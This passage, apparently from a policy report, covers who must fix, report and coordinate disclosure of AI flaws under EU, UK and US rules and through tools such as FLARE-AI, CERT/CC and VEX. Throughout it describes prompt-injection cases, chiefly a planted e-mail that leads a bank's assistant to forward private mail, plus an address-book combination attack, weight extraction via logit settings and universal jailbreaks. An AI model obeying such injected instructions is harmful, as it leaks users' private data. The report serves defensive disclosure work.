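A responsibility chart does not give the bank a right to a repair. CoSAI leaves liability, remedies and enforcement to law and contracts, and advises organisations to cover them in the agreement at each boundary between layers.

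A deployer may have to compensate a customer even if a supplier made the mistake. CoSAI cites an airline that had to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its real policy on bereavement fares. If a bank loses a similar case, it can recover the money from the chatbot's builder only if their contract or the general law allows it.

The most useful contract clauses for security findings cover how quickly the parties respond and what information they keep and share. The bank could require the builder to acknowledge a report within a day, keep records of tool use, and forward any finding that concerns the model. The builder would need matching promises from the model developer, such as notice before an update and a contact who accepts reports of injections. Without them, the builder may promise the bank a repair that it cannot get from the developer.

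Unequal bargaining power limits how well contracts can divide responsibility. A large bank can negotiate with a small builder, but the builder probably has to accept the model developer's standard terms. The organisation with the least ability to change the model may then carry most of the contractual risk.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The information must help those companies understand what the model can and cannot do, and the provider must keep it up to date. This duty to inform does not oblige the provider to retrain the model whenever a builder finds a new prompt injection.

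Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. These providers must test their models with adversarial methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the models against cyberattacks. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty to mitigate is the closest these articles come to requiring providers to fix a model, but a leak from one bank's mailbox would probably not count as a systemic risk.

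A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that this happens when the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. A builder that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand e-mails would fall far below this threshold, so it would not take over the model provider's duties.

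Different rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on it, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must generally give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. Some free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, but general-purpose models are not.

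The provider of a high-risk system must correct it if it breaks the rules, and must report serious incidents to the national authority. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is shorter for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Incident reporting for high-risk systems will probably have little effect before those dates, because it depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk. The bank's mail assistant would probably not be high-risk unless the bank used it for something like deciding who gets a loan.

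### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software sold in the EU, which it calls "products with digital elements". It places most duties on the manufacturer, defined as the organisation that markets a product under its own name after developing it or having it developed. An application builder could therefore be a manufacturer even if it did not train the model.

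Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware.
2. A full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware.
3. A final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident.

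The reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one online platform. The regulation requires manufacturers to report, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page says that "all entities" must now do so. The bank would not have to report the assistant's flaw under this rule unless it sold the assistant under its own name.

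A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The researcher's published e-mail would not trigger a report, but evidence of criminals using it against the bank could. SSVC similarly distinguishes a public proof of concept from active exploitation. The final report's deadline depends on when a remedy is available. If nobody can retrain the model, the builder's 14 days might start only once it offers a mitigation, such as a version without the forwarding tool.

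Companies may disagree about when they became aware. In Addleshaw Goddard's reading, a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period. The security firm Schutzwerk's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), puts the start slightly later, when an initial assessment establishes exploitation with reasonable certainty. The builder must make that assessment without delay, so it cannot postpone the start by leaving the bank's complaint unread. It also needs its own record of when it reached a conclusion, because the platform does not yet record when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

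The manufacturer must inform affected users as well as reporting to an authority and, where necessary, explain how users can protect themselves. If it fails to inform them in time, the CSIRT may do so itself. The notice to users could be more useful to the bank than the official report, since it might explain how to switch off the forwarding tool.

### Flaws in components

Most of the manufacturer's other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and must deal with the vulnerability in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation with the component's maintainer.

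Under these rules, a seller must do more than report a finding upstream and wait. If the builder's product includes a faulty open-source library for reading attachments, the builder must tell the library's maintainers, and it must still protect its own customers if the maintainers do nothing. It must also choose components with due care, even free ones that nobody sells.

Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time. They must also give users an easily identifiable contact for reporting vulnerabilities. This would help a professional user of the builder's assistant more than a bank customer who does not know the builder's name.

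According to Schutzwerk, the reporting duty now covers products already on the market, but the other requirements will apply to them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. An assistant sold in 2025 and left largely unchanged could therefore be subject to the reporting duty but not the Act's duty to fix. A change to its tools might end that exemption if the change affected the assistant's compliance with the security requirements or altered its intended purpose.

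### How far hosted models fall within the Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers some online services, which it calls remote data processing solutions. According to Schutzwerk, a service qualifies if it processes data at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed the software or had it designed under its own responsibility.

Under this test, the same model may be part of one product but not another. If a model developer sells a chat app that depends on its own hosted model, the model service probably counts as part of the app. If a separate builder's app uses the same model through an API, the model meets the first two conditions but probably fails the third, because the developer did not design it for the builder. According to Schutzwerk's summary of the Commission's guidance, a general storage service from another company is likewise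 normally not part of the product, but the manufacturer must assess it as a dependency. Applying this to hosted models is an inference that no court has tested.

If the inference is right, the law places stricter duties on the builder than on the model developer. The builder would have to consider the model's weaknesses and protect its product against them, while the developer would have no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act to repair the model for the builder. The AI Act would entitle the builder to information about the model but, in most cases, not to a retrained version.

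An assistant that the bank's staff use only through a website may be outside the Act. The Act excludes websites that do not support a product's functionality. For cloud services such as SaaS, it refers to NIS2, a separate directive on network security that applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers. Moving an assistant from an installed app to a website could therefore change which law applies without changing how the assistant responds to the planted e-mail.

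High-risk AI products can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. To avoid duplicate work, the EU treats a product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, if the manufacturer's declaration shows the required level of protection.

### The UK code, the ETSI standard and American law

The UK government's code of practice is voluntary, but it comes closer than the AI Act to describing a repair process for ordinary AI flaws. Under the code, Developers should provide security updates where possible and notify System Operators, who pass the updates on to End-users. Developers should have a contingency plan for when they cannot provide an update. They should also test a major update as if it were a new model, and help System Operators evaluate changes, for example by offering a preview.

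This wording suits model flaws because it allows for cases where no update exists, but its broad definition of a Developer leaves open who must write the update. ETSI's standard puts the same requirements in a form that customers can cite in contracts, though it creates no legal duty by itself. In July 2026, following the standard would not have given a company any presumption of compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act because, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU had not yet formally listed any standard for that purpose.

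No general US federal law requires AI companies to fix or report flaws in their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally intensive models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents in terms of physical harm and catastrophic risk, so leaked bank e-mails would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, also aimed at large developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

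The next table separates the three kinds of duty.

| Rule | Fix | Inform | Report to an authority | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Mitigate systemic risks (largest models only) | Give documentation to downstream providers | Serious incidents (largest models only) | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Provider corrects a system that breaks the rules | Deployer tells the provider about serious incidents | Provider reports serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
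| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | None | Manufacturer tells affected users | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: other duties | Manufacturer handles vulnerabilities, including those in components | Manufacturer tells the component's maintainer | None for unexploited vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Developer provides updates where possible | Developer tells System Operators, who tell End-users | None | Voluntary |
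| California's frontier AI law | None for individual flaws | Developer publishes its safety framework | Critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |

At the end of 2026, the builder of the bank's assistant has the firmest of these duties. If the Cyber Resilience Act covers its product and criminals exploit the flaw, the builder must tell the authorities and affected users. None of the rules in the table yet gives the bank a clear legal right to a repair, although its contract might. Organisations can also report voluntarily through the channels described in the next section.

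### A flaw that exists only in the combination

Assigning each layer to its owner works less well when an attack succeeds even though every layer does what its owner promised. Suppose the builder lets the assistant forward mail only to people in the bank's address book, and the model developer has warned that the model sometimes obeys instructions in documents. The bank then turns on a mail feature that adds each new correspondent to the address book. A stranger can now send one harmless message to get into the address book and another to make the assistant forward private e-mails.

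The model behaves as documented, the forwarding limit works, and the address book updates itself as advertised, so separate reviews could pass all three. The leak appears only when somebody tests them together, and the builder may not know that the bank has changed its mail settings.

CoSAI partly answers this by making the application developer accountable for integration security and for connections to data, so the builder would be responsible for this flaw. The deploying organisation remains accountable for deciding what data the assistant can reach. The bank can therefore turn off the automatic address book at once, while the builder replaces it with a list that only an administrator can edit.

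The Cyber Resilience Act also supports making the builder responsible, because a manufacturer's risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable use and the product's operating environment. Builders should probably expect automatic address books, since they are common. According to Schutzwerk, under the Commission's guidance a manufacturer cannot use a vague disclaimer to shift an unresolved design problem to the customer. An instruction to "use only with trusted contacts" would probably not be enough if the product could not tell trusted contacts from others.

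It is less clear whether the builder must report the flaw. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities applies to those "contained in" the product, and the builder might argue that this one arises from the bank's settings. The rule on severe incidents could still apply, because it covers anything that impairs a product's ability to protect sensitive data. The builder should consider both rules before deciding it has nothing to report.

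None of these rules ensures that somebody looks for such flaws before an attacker does. CoSAI's implementation plan includes exercises in which a customer and its vendors practice responding to incidents. Those exercises would be more useful if they used the customer's actual settings and if the contract named one company to lead the investigation until the cause was clear. The builder is usually the best choice, since it deals with both the bank and the model developer. If the bank connected the model to the mailbox without a builder, the bank would have to lead.

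### Weights that the developer cannot recall

An open-weight model separates the ability to create a fix from the ability to install it. Suppose a developer publishes a model in March, learns in June that the planted e-mail works on it, and releases a retrained version in July. By then, thousands of organisations may have copies of the March version on their own servers. The developer can't update those copies, and the organisations may not be able to retrain them.

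One of CoSAI's tables makes the organisation that hosts the model fully accountable for its behaviour, while another leaves the model provider accountable for built-in guardrails even when the customer runs everything else. The two can be reconciled by dividing the work over time. The developer should warn users and improve the next version, and each organisation that holds a copy should replace it or limit what the model can do.

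The Cyber Resilience Act assigns responsibility partly according to whether a company makes money from its software. A company that gives software away without monetising it is generally not subject to the manufacturer's duties, but it may be if it gives the software away to sell hosting or other services. The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards, which are organisations that provide sustained support for free software meant for commercial use. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says stewards must report to the extent that they are involved in development, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page adds "once applicable", which suggests that their duty has not yet begun.

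Many open-weight models may not qualify as open source under this Act, which requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the software. A licence that forbids certain uses could fail that test. Whether weights are software is also debatable, since the Act defines software as computer code and a weight file consists mostly of numbers. However the weights are classified, a builder who sells an app containing a downloaded model must secure the app.

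A developer that counts as a manufacturer can sometimes stop fixing an old version once it has released a new one, but only if users can switch free of charge and without extra costs for their hardware or software environment. Schutzwerk notes that new hardware counts as an extra cost, whereas ordinary testing and configuration do not. If the July model runs on the same servers as the March model, the developer may be able to direct everyone to the July model. If the July model needs twice as much memory, the developer may have to keep dealing with flaws in the March model until its support period ends.

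Informing people who hold copies of a downloadable model is difficult because the developer may not know who they are. A notice on the download page will reach only people who return to it, and other sites may have copied the files. CoSAI expects model providers to publish and maintain vulnerability disclosures, which careful users can at least monitor. The AI Act helps less because it does not require providers of free and open-source models to give downstream companies the usual documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

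The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities, where it applies, continues after a product's support period ends, as Addleshaw Goddard and Schutzwerk both explain. It would not apply when someone jailbreaks a downloaded model on their own computer, because active exploitation is defined as an attack on a system without its owner's permission, and here the attacker owns the system.

Responsibility for such a jailbreak is also the hardest to divide by control. The person who controls the copy wants the forbidden answer and has no reason to install a safer version. The developer has reason to act but is no longer able to, so its most effective safeguards are those it applies before release. Article 55's duties to test and mitigate do not cover open-weight models without systemic risk.

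## Notifying every affected party through a coordinator

An organisation can look after its own layer of an AI product only if it hears of a problem there, and a report sent only to the bank may never reach the model developer. Some researchers think a single report should go to every organisation the flaw may affect, often through a coordinator, so that the finder does not have to choose one recipient. They think each organisation should then triage the report for its own products.

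SSVC suits this arrangement because its decision trees let the builder and the bank set different priorities from the same facts. Work can begin before anyone settles who is at fault. Sharing should help most with transferable flaws, since a jailbreak that works on four companies' models needs a response from all four. But a shared report does not put anyone in charge, and a company that sees three others on the list may wait for one of them to act.

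### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool for sending such reports that shares its name with their study. They first compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations: 14 academic researchers, nine people from AI developers, six from incident databases, five from AI safety organisations, four from coordination bodies, three from bug bounty platforms and eight others. The experts saw early versions of the tool, and the security researchers among them used it to report real flaws they had found.

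| System | Accepts findings about | Anonymous reports | Sharing or coordination | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne form) | Its own systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI vulnerability programme) | Its own systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | Its own systems | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd form) | Its own systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
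| CISA | Any system | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | No | Yes | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any system | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | Any system | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents | Any system | No | No | Yes |
| OECD reporting framework | Any system | No | Yes | Yes |

Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, nine offer a route to publication, and eight have a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. Only CERT/CC's does all three and also takes findings about any system. Yet AI researchers were less aware of CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security specialists were.

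The counts describe policies, and coordination in practice may be worse. Three of the eight systems with a coordination process belong to model developers, but there is little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. The public cannot submit reports through the OECD framework because it has no public form.

From the comparison and the consultations, Longpre and colleagues identified five design challenges:

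1. **Finding a channel.** Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports, or which channel suits which flaw. Few could tell in advance whether they could stay anonymous or publish later.
2. **Scope and categories.** Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. Organisations also classify harms differently, so a recipient cannot easily reuse another's report.
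3. **Details for triage.** Reporters want short forms, while recipients want enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
4. **Sharing.** Coordinators have no common machine-readable format for AI flaws. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the flaw is already public, which recipients consider critical for setting priorities.
5. **Illegal material.** Evidence that a model generates child sexual abuse material may be illegal even to possess. In the comparison, only the AI Incident Database's form gives guidance about this.

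### How FLARE-AI builds and sends a report

A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI stops the ordinary submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The planted e-mail would probably count as a vulnerability while only the researcher has used it, and as a security incident once criminals have.

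The reporter then identifies the affected system and describes the flaw. The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory, and earlier answers determine which of the others appear. Optional fields cover steps to reproduce the flaw, a session identifier that helps the developer find the relevant logs, and statistics on how often the attack works. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the process Cattell and colleagues proposed, would in effect make such statistics compulsory. FLARE-AI also has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, because academic researchers pointed out that some model behavior, such as flattery, may barely affect one user but do real harm across millions.

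The finished report is a file in JSON or JSON-LD. JSON is a text format with labelled fields that programs can read. JSON-LD adds links between the items, so a program can connect the model in a report to its version and developer. The study's sample report describes how someone used an API's logit settings to extract the final layer of weights from OpenAI models. It has fields for the model, the severity ("high"), the prevalence ("uncommon"), the steps to reproduce the attack and the reporter's plan to publish within 30 days.

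FLARE-AI uses these labels to suggest recipients. Tagging a model adds its developer to the list, along with relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases. FLARE-AI also suggests CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities and incident databases for harms that have already happened. The reporter chooses from the list, and FLARE-AI sends the report through APIs and official e-mail addresses, converting it to the format each recipient uses. Reporters who prefer to handle this themselves can download the file without having FLARE-AI send it to anyone.

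The suggestions can miss affected parties if the tag is incomplete. The sample report tags one OpenAI model and lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as its channels. Another developer whose API offered the same settings might have the same weakness, but it would learn of the flaw only if the reporter included that developer or marked the flaw as universal, or if a coordinator noticed the connection.

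Notifying every affected party is even harder with the bank's assistant. A customer who does not know which model it uses can select "unknown", but FLARE-AI then cannot suggest a developer. A researcher who knows the model can reach its developer, but the model's name does not identify the builder or the bank, the two organisations that could stop the leak that afternoon. The researcher or a coordinator would have to add them.

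### What FLARE-AI leaves open

Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination, and leave this to future work, so there is no evidence yet that it shortens repair times. The user sessions did improve the form. For example, coordinators found the phrase "real-world" ambiguous, so the form now asks whether harm has already occurred. Several of the researchers work for organisations that receive reports, including CERT/CC and Google, which may help adoption but makes an independent evaluation more important.

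Longpre and colleagues also leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning, API dependencies or shared training data to future work. This is a large gap because calling a model through an API, as the bank's assistant does, is one of the most common ways to build an AI product, and the tool does not yet fully support it.

Large organisations can more easily build software to process machine-readable reports. A small application builder may receive the same file by e-mail and have nobody who knows what to do with it. A builder legally required to report an exploited vulnerability would also still have to use the official channel, because FLARE-AI is not a compliance tool.

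By default, FLARE-AI keeps no reports on a server, which gives attackers less to steal. But the study describes interfaces that let recipients retrieve and export reports in bulk, and it is unclear how these interfaces would work without a stored copy.

### CERT/CC's handling of AI cases

A human coordinator could fill some of the gaps in automatic routing. FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for managing cases with the organisations involved. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review each report. If they think it warrants disclosure, they arrange that with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. The bank's builder is an integrator because it combines other companies' components into a product, so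 it could hear about the planted e-mail even if the researcher didn't know the builder existed.

The review also screens out some findings. Under CERT/CC's triage tree, a finding that involves many suppliers is more likely to be coordinated than one about a single bank's assistant, so a finder with a narrow but serious case may still have to contact the builder directly.

CERT/CC had studied AI flaws well before FLARE-AI. In 2021, its staff examined how vulnerability management might adapt to machine learning by considering what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*). In 2024, CERT/CC specialists published a report on lessons from coordinating AI and machine-learning cases. Longpre and colleagues cite that report as an extension of ordinary coordinated disclosure to AI.

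CERT/CC also publishes a list of common challenges in disclosure. It wrote the list for the Internet of Things (household and industrial devices with network connections), but later recognised that many of the challenges also apply to AI and other emerging systems. CERT/CC now tags each entry with the kinds of system it affects most. Internet of Things devices often contain parts from many suppliers, so some of the difficulty of coordinating an AI case is probably familiar from those devices.

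A newer difficulty is that an attack on a model may work only some of the time. A coordinator with five recipients may get five different success rates and have to decide whether the recipients are all describing the same flaw.

### Sharing among model developers

Developers can also warn one another without a public coordinator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it to exchange jailbreaks, defences and datasets, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data.

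The agreement could spread a warning quickly among a few well-staffed companies. But there is no public information on how much they use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for that information. The agreement also does not directly help a small builder outside the forum. If one member tells another about the planted e-mail, both might improve their models, but the bank's assistant would still have its forwarding tool.

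### Jailbreak reports and non-disclosure agreements

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) may prevent researchers from warning other affected developers about the jailbreaks that most need wide sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign an NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's terms forbid disclosure outside the programme without its consent, even after a fix, and OpenAI's terms cover every prompt, output, finding and message. Neither agreement clearly allows a participant to tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model.

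Outside these programmes, a report may go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging such reports, because a record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence, though one unanswered e-mail is not enough to establish that motive.

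Google has a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer may block one family of attacks in days and still need years to make its model robust.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that developers could make now:

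- **Narrower NDAs.** Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could always tell governments and other affected developers.
- **A public severity guide.** An outside expert could check a developer's rating, and a researcher could ideally appeal against it.
- **Permanent channels.** Programmes would run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two on one narrow subject.
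- **Regular sharing.** Developers would exchange jailbreak data and mitigations as a matter of routine.

Anthropic already partly does this in its programme for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities. Anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, report it to other developers and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay for findings, and it does not cover weapons or other kinds of harm. Still, it is good evidence that a developer can accept dangerous findings without requiring submitters to keep them secret forever.

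In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would take reports, rate them by one standard, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy. It would then help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how long each model's fixes took, which is evidence that is now missing.

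The clearinghouse would verify the identity of everyone who submits a report, whereas FLARE-AI allows anonymity. Identity checks make sense for someone handling weapons-related prompts, but they might deter an employee who has found a flaw in their own company's product. Funding from developers could also compromise the clearinghouse's independence unless the developers had no say in its ratings.

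### From an upstream finding to a downstream product

Even after the model developer and the builder have been told, some customers may still not know whether their own products are at risk. When a vulnerability appears in a shared component, customers ask their suppliers about it. A supplier can answer them all at once with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which CISA's *Minimum Requirements for VEX* (2023) describes as machine-readable information on a product's status regarding a vulnerability. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) lists the discovery of an upstream vulnerability as a common reason to issue one.

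CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) sets out the minimum contents. The builder of the bank's assistant might fill them in like this:

| Required information | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Author, author's role and time | The builder, as supplier, 9 a.m. on 3 June |
| Product | Mail assistant, version 4.2 |
| Vulnerability | An identifier and a short description of the injection |
| Status | Affected |

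A second statement could mark the builder's staff-handbook assistant as unaffected, so a bank using both products would know which to deal with first.

Suppliers must know what is in their products to write such statements. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of a product's components, and CISA designed VEX to work with SBOMs without requiring them. An inventory for an AI product should list the model and its exact version. Ideally, it would also list the filters, tools, data sources and system prompt, because any of these can determine whether an injection succeeds.

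Hosted models make such an inventory hard to keep accurate. Each time the model behind the API changes, a VEX statement about version 4.2 of the assistant would need a new test and a new date, even if the builder had changed nothing.

The CVE Program has been testing a way to put suppliers' answers in the CVE record itself, through its Supplier Authorized Data Publisher (ADP) pilot. An ADP is an organisation that may add information to records written by others. The program discussed the pilot and VEX adoption with CVE Numbering Authorities at a workshop in October 2025. The CVE Board planned to begin in November with only a few suppliers and to test adding either a supplier's full information to the record or only a link to it.

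Suppliers began adding information to official CVE records on 1 April 2026, according to the CVE Program's *Supplier ADP (SADP) Pilot*. An earlier version of the project's page, the CVE Program's *SADP Pilot*, lists Microsoft, Red Hat, Oracle, Siemens and HeroDevs as participants. The CVE Program's May newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2026), presents the pilot as a way to explore the benefits of VEX-like status information in upstream records. Siemens, which argued for the scheme, finds it useful when a vulnerability originates in a component someone else wrote.

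The pilot would be of limited use to the bank's builder. Only suppliers that are CVE Numbering Authorities can take part, and a small builder probably is not one. The supplier also needs an existing CVE record to add its status to, and under OpenAI's policy, flaws on OpenAI's own servers generally have none.

CISA allows VEX to use identifiers other than CVE numbers, so a builder could in principle cite the identifier that every FLARE-AI report has. This would work only if the builder's customers could look up the report, and no source yet describes anyone citing a report this way.

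Better formats will not solve the whole problem. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat explained that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match upstream vulnerabilities to downstream products, even for ordinary software. Poor matches produce false alarms, which people have to check by hand. Models that companies resell under their own brand names would probably be harder to match.

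### The risk of leaks

Every extra organisation that receives a report might reveal the flaw before a fix is ready. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 400 | 98% |

The 1% is invented, and real leaks may not be independent, but the table shows why the size of the group matters. Telling five model developers about a jailbreak adds little risk, but telling all 400 builders that use one model is close to publishing it. A leak may also do more harm than it would for an ordinary software bug, because an attacker who reads a bug report may still have to write an exploit, whereas the text of the planted e-mail is already the exploit.

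OpenAI has proposed a compromise for critical flaws in widely used software. As Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, reports, the plan grew out of a two-month response to flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Its five stages widen the circle gradually:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and prepare a fix.
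2. Affected organisations that need time to prepare receive early notice.
3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Maintainers inform more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Whether an organisation hears about a flaw early depends on whether it protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep a secret. Each recipient gets only the details it needs. The maintainers make the final decision, and they reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks or attackers start to use it.

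The plan is for conventional software, but it could work for the planted e-mail. The model developer and the bank's builder would get the full text first, because they need it to test their fixes. Other builders could get a shorter warning advising them to restrict any tool that forwards mail. A clever attacker might still guess the rest, and OpenAI warns that limited details can reveal a vulnerability. A model developer that wanted to keep an embarrassing jailbreak quiet would also be a worse choice than PHP's maintainers to have the final say, and an independent coordinator would be better.

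Secrecy also protects users less if attackers can find the same flaw. A contributor to oss-sec, a mailing list about open-source security, argued that language models have made old vulnerabilities much easier to discover, so maintainers should worry about attackers finding flaws before they are fixed, as well as about leaks. Similarly, anyone can try simple prompt injections, so notifying many parties early probably does more good than harm. If a complex jailbreak took an expert months to find, the coordinator should tell fewer parties and wait longer before notifying others.

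### The load on coordinators

Wide sharing also depends on somebody having time to read the reports. On 30 July 2026, the CVE Program held a forum on vulnerabilities found with AI, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants described a tenfold or greater increase in reports, with many duplicates and false alarms. Most now considered triage a bigger bottleneck than discovery, and many mentioned burnout.

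These accounts come from people who chose to attend, and the organisers treated their survey as a trial run. A minority had noticed no meaningful change. Participants were discussing ordinary software bugs, but the same coordinators can receive reports of model flaws, and handling PHP bugs leaves them less time for prompt injection.

Daniel Larson of CISA said that CVE Numbering Authorities of last resort, which assign identifiers when no other authority covers a product, now receive more findings about abandoned projects and components with no obvious owner. These authorities depend on suppliers to confirm technical details, and overloaded suppliers may not answer before the planned publication date. Prompt injection in a product with three makers would present the same problem of working out whom to notify.

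Fixes have not kept up with discoveries either. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that security engineers using OpenAI's models found hundreds of issues across 19 open-source projects. They had merged dozens of patches, but many more issues were still in coordinated disclosure. NIST once aimed to add details such as severity scores to every CVE record, but now prioritizes them by risk because there are too many.

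AI tools also reduce some of the work. Forum participants use them to draft CVE records, reproduce bugs and find the right contacts. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One reported that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still review them. Patch generators can help fix code, but they cannot retrain another organization's model.

The CVE Program wants large AI companies to check their findings more thoroughly before reporting them. In its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, due to run for six months, a participating company must reproduce each finding, have a person validate it, look for duplicates and suggest a fix where feasible. If the supplier is a numbering authority, the company must leave the CVE identifier to the supplier. Otherwise, it must notify the supplier, and if no other authority has assigned an identifier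 and published the record after 72 hours, the company may do so, which leaves little time for a volunteer maintainer with a backlog.

FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send, which could add to recipients' workload. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood the system, and suggested using software to detect reports with similar meanings. FLARE-AI doesn't require steps to reproduce the flaw, so a weak report could reach many organisations in a tidy format. Forum participants had already found that a polished report is no longer a sign of a real vulnerability.

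A coordinator can save recipients' time by checking reports before forwarding them. Suppose finders send 100 reports that each concern the same five companies, and ten of the reports are valid. If every report goes straight to all five companies, they make 500 assessments in total. If a coordinator forwards only the ten valid reports, the coordinator makes 100 assessments and the companies make 50, for a total of 150. But if the coordinator has a month's backlog, the ten real flaws stay open for an extra month.

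The best route therefore depends on what the finder has already established. A researcher who has shown that the planted e-mail works on the bank's assistant, and how often, should send the evidence to the bank, the builder and the model developer at once. A coordinator can investigate whether the e-mail also works on other companies' assistants while those three organisations contain the leak.

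## Whether unwanted model behaviour counts as a vulnerability

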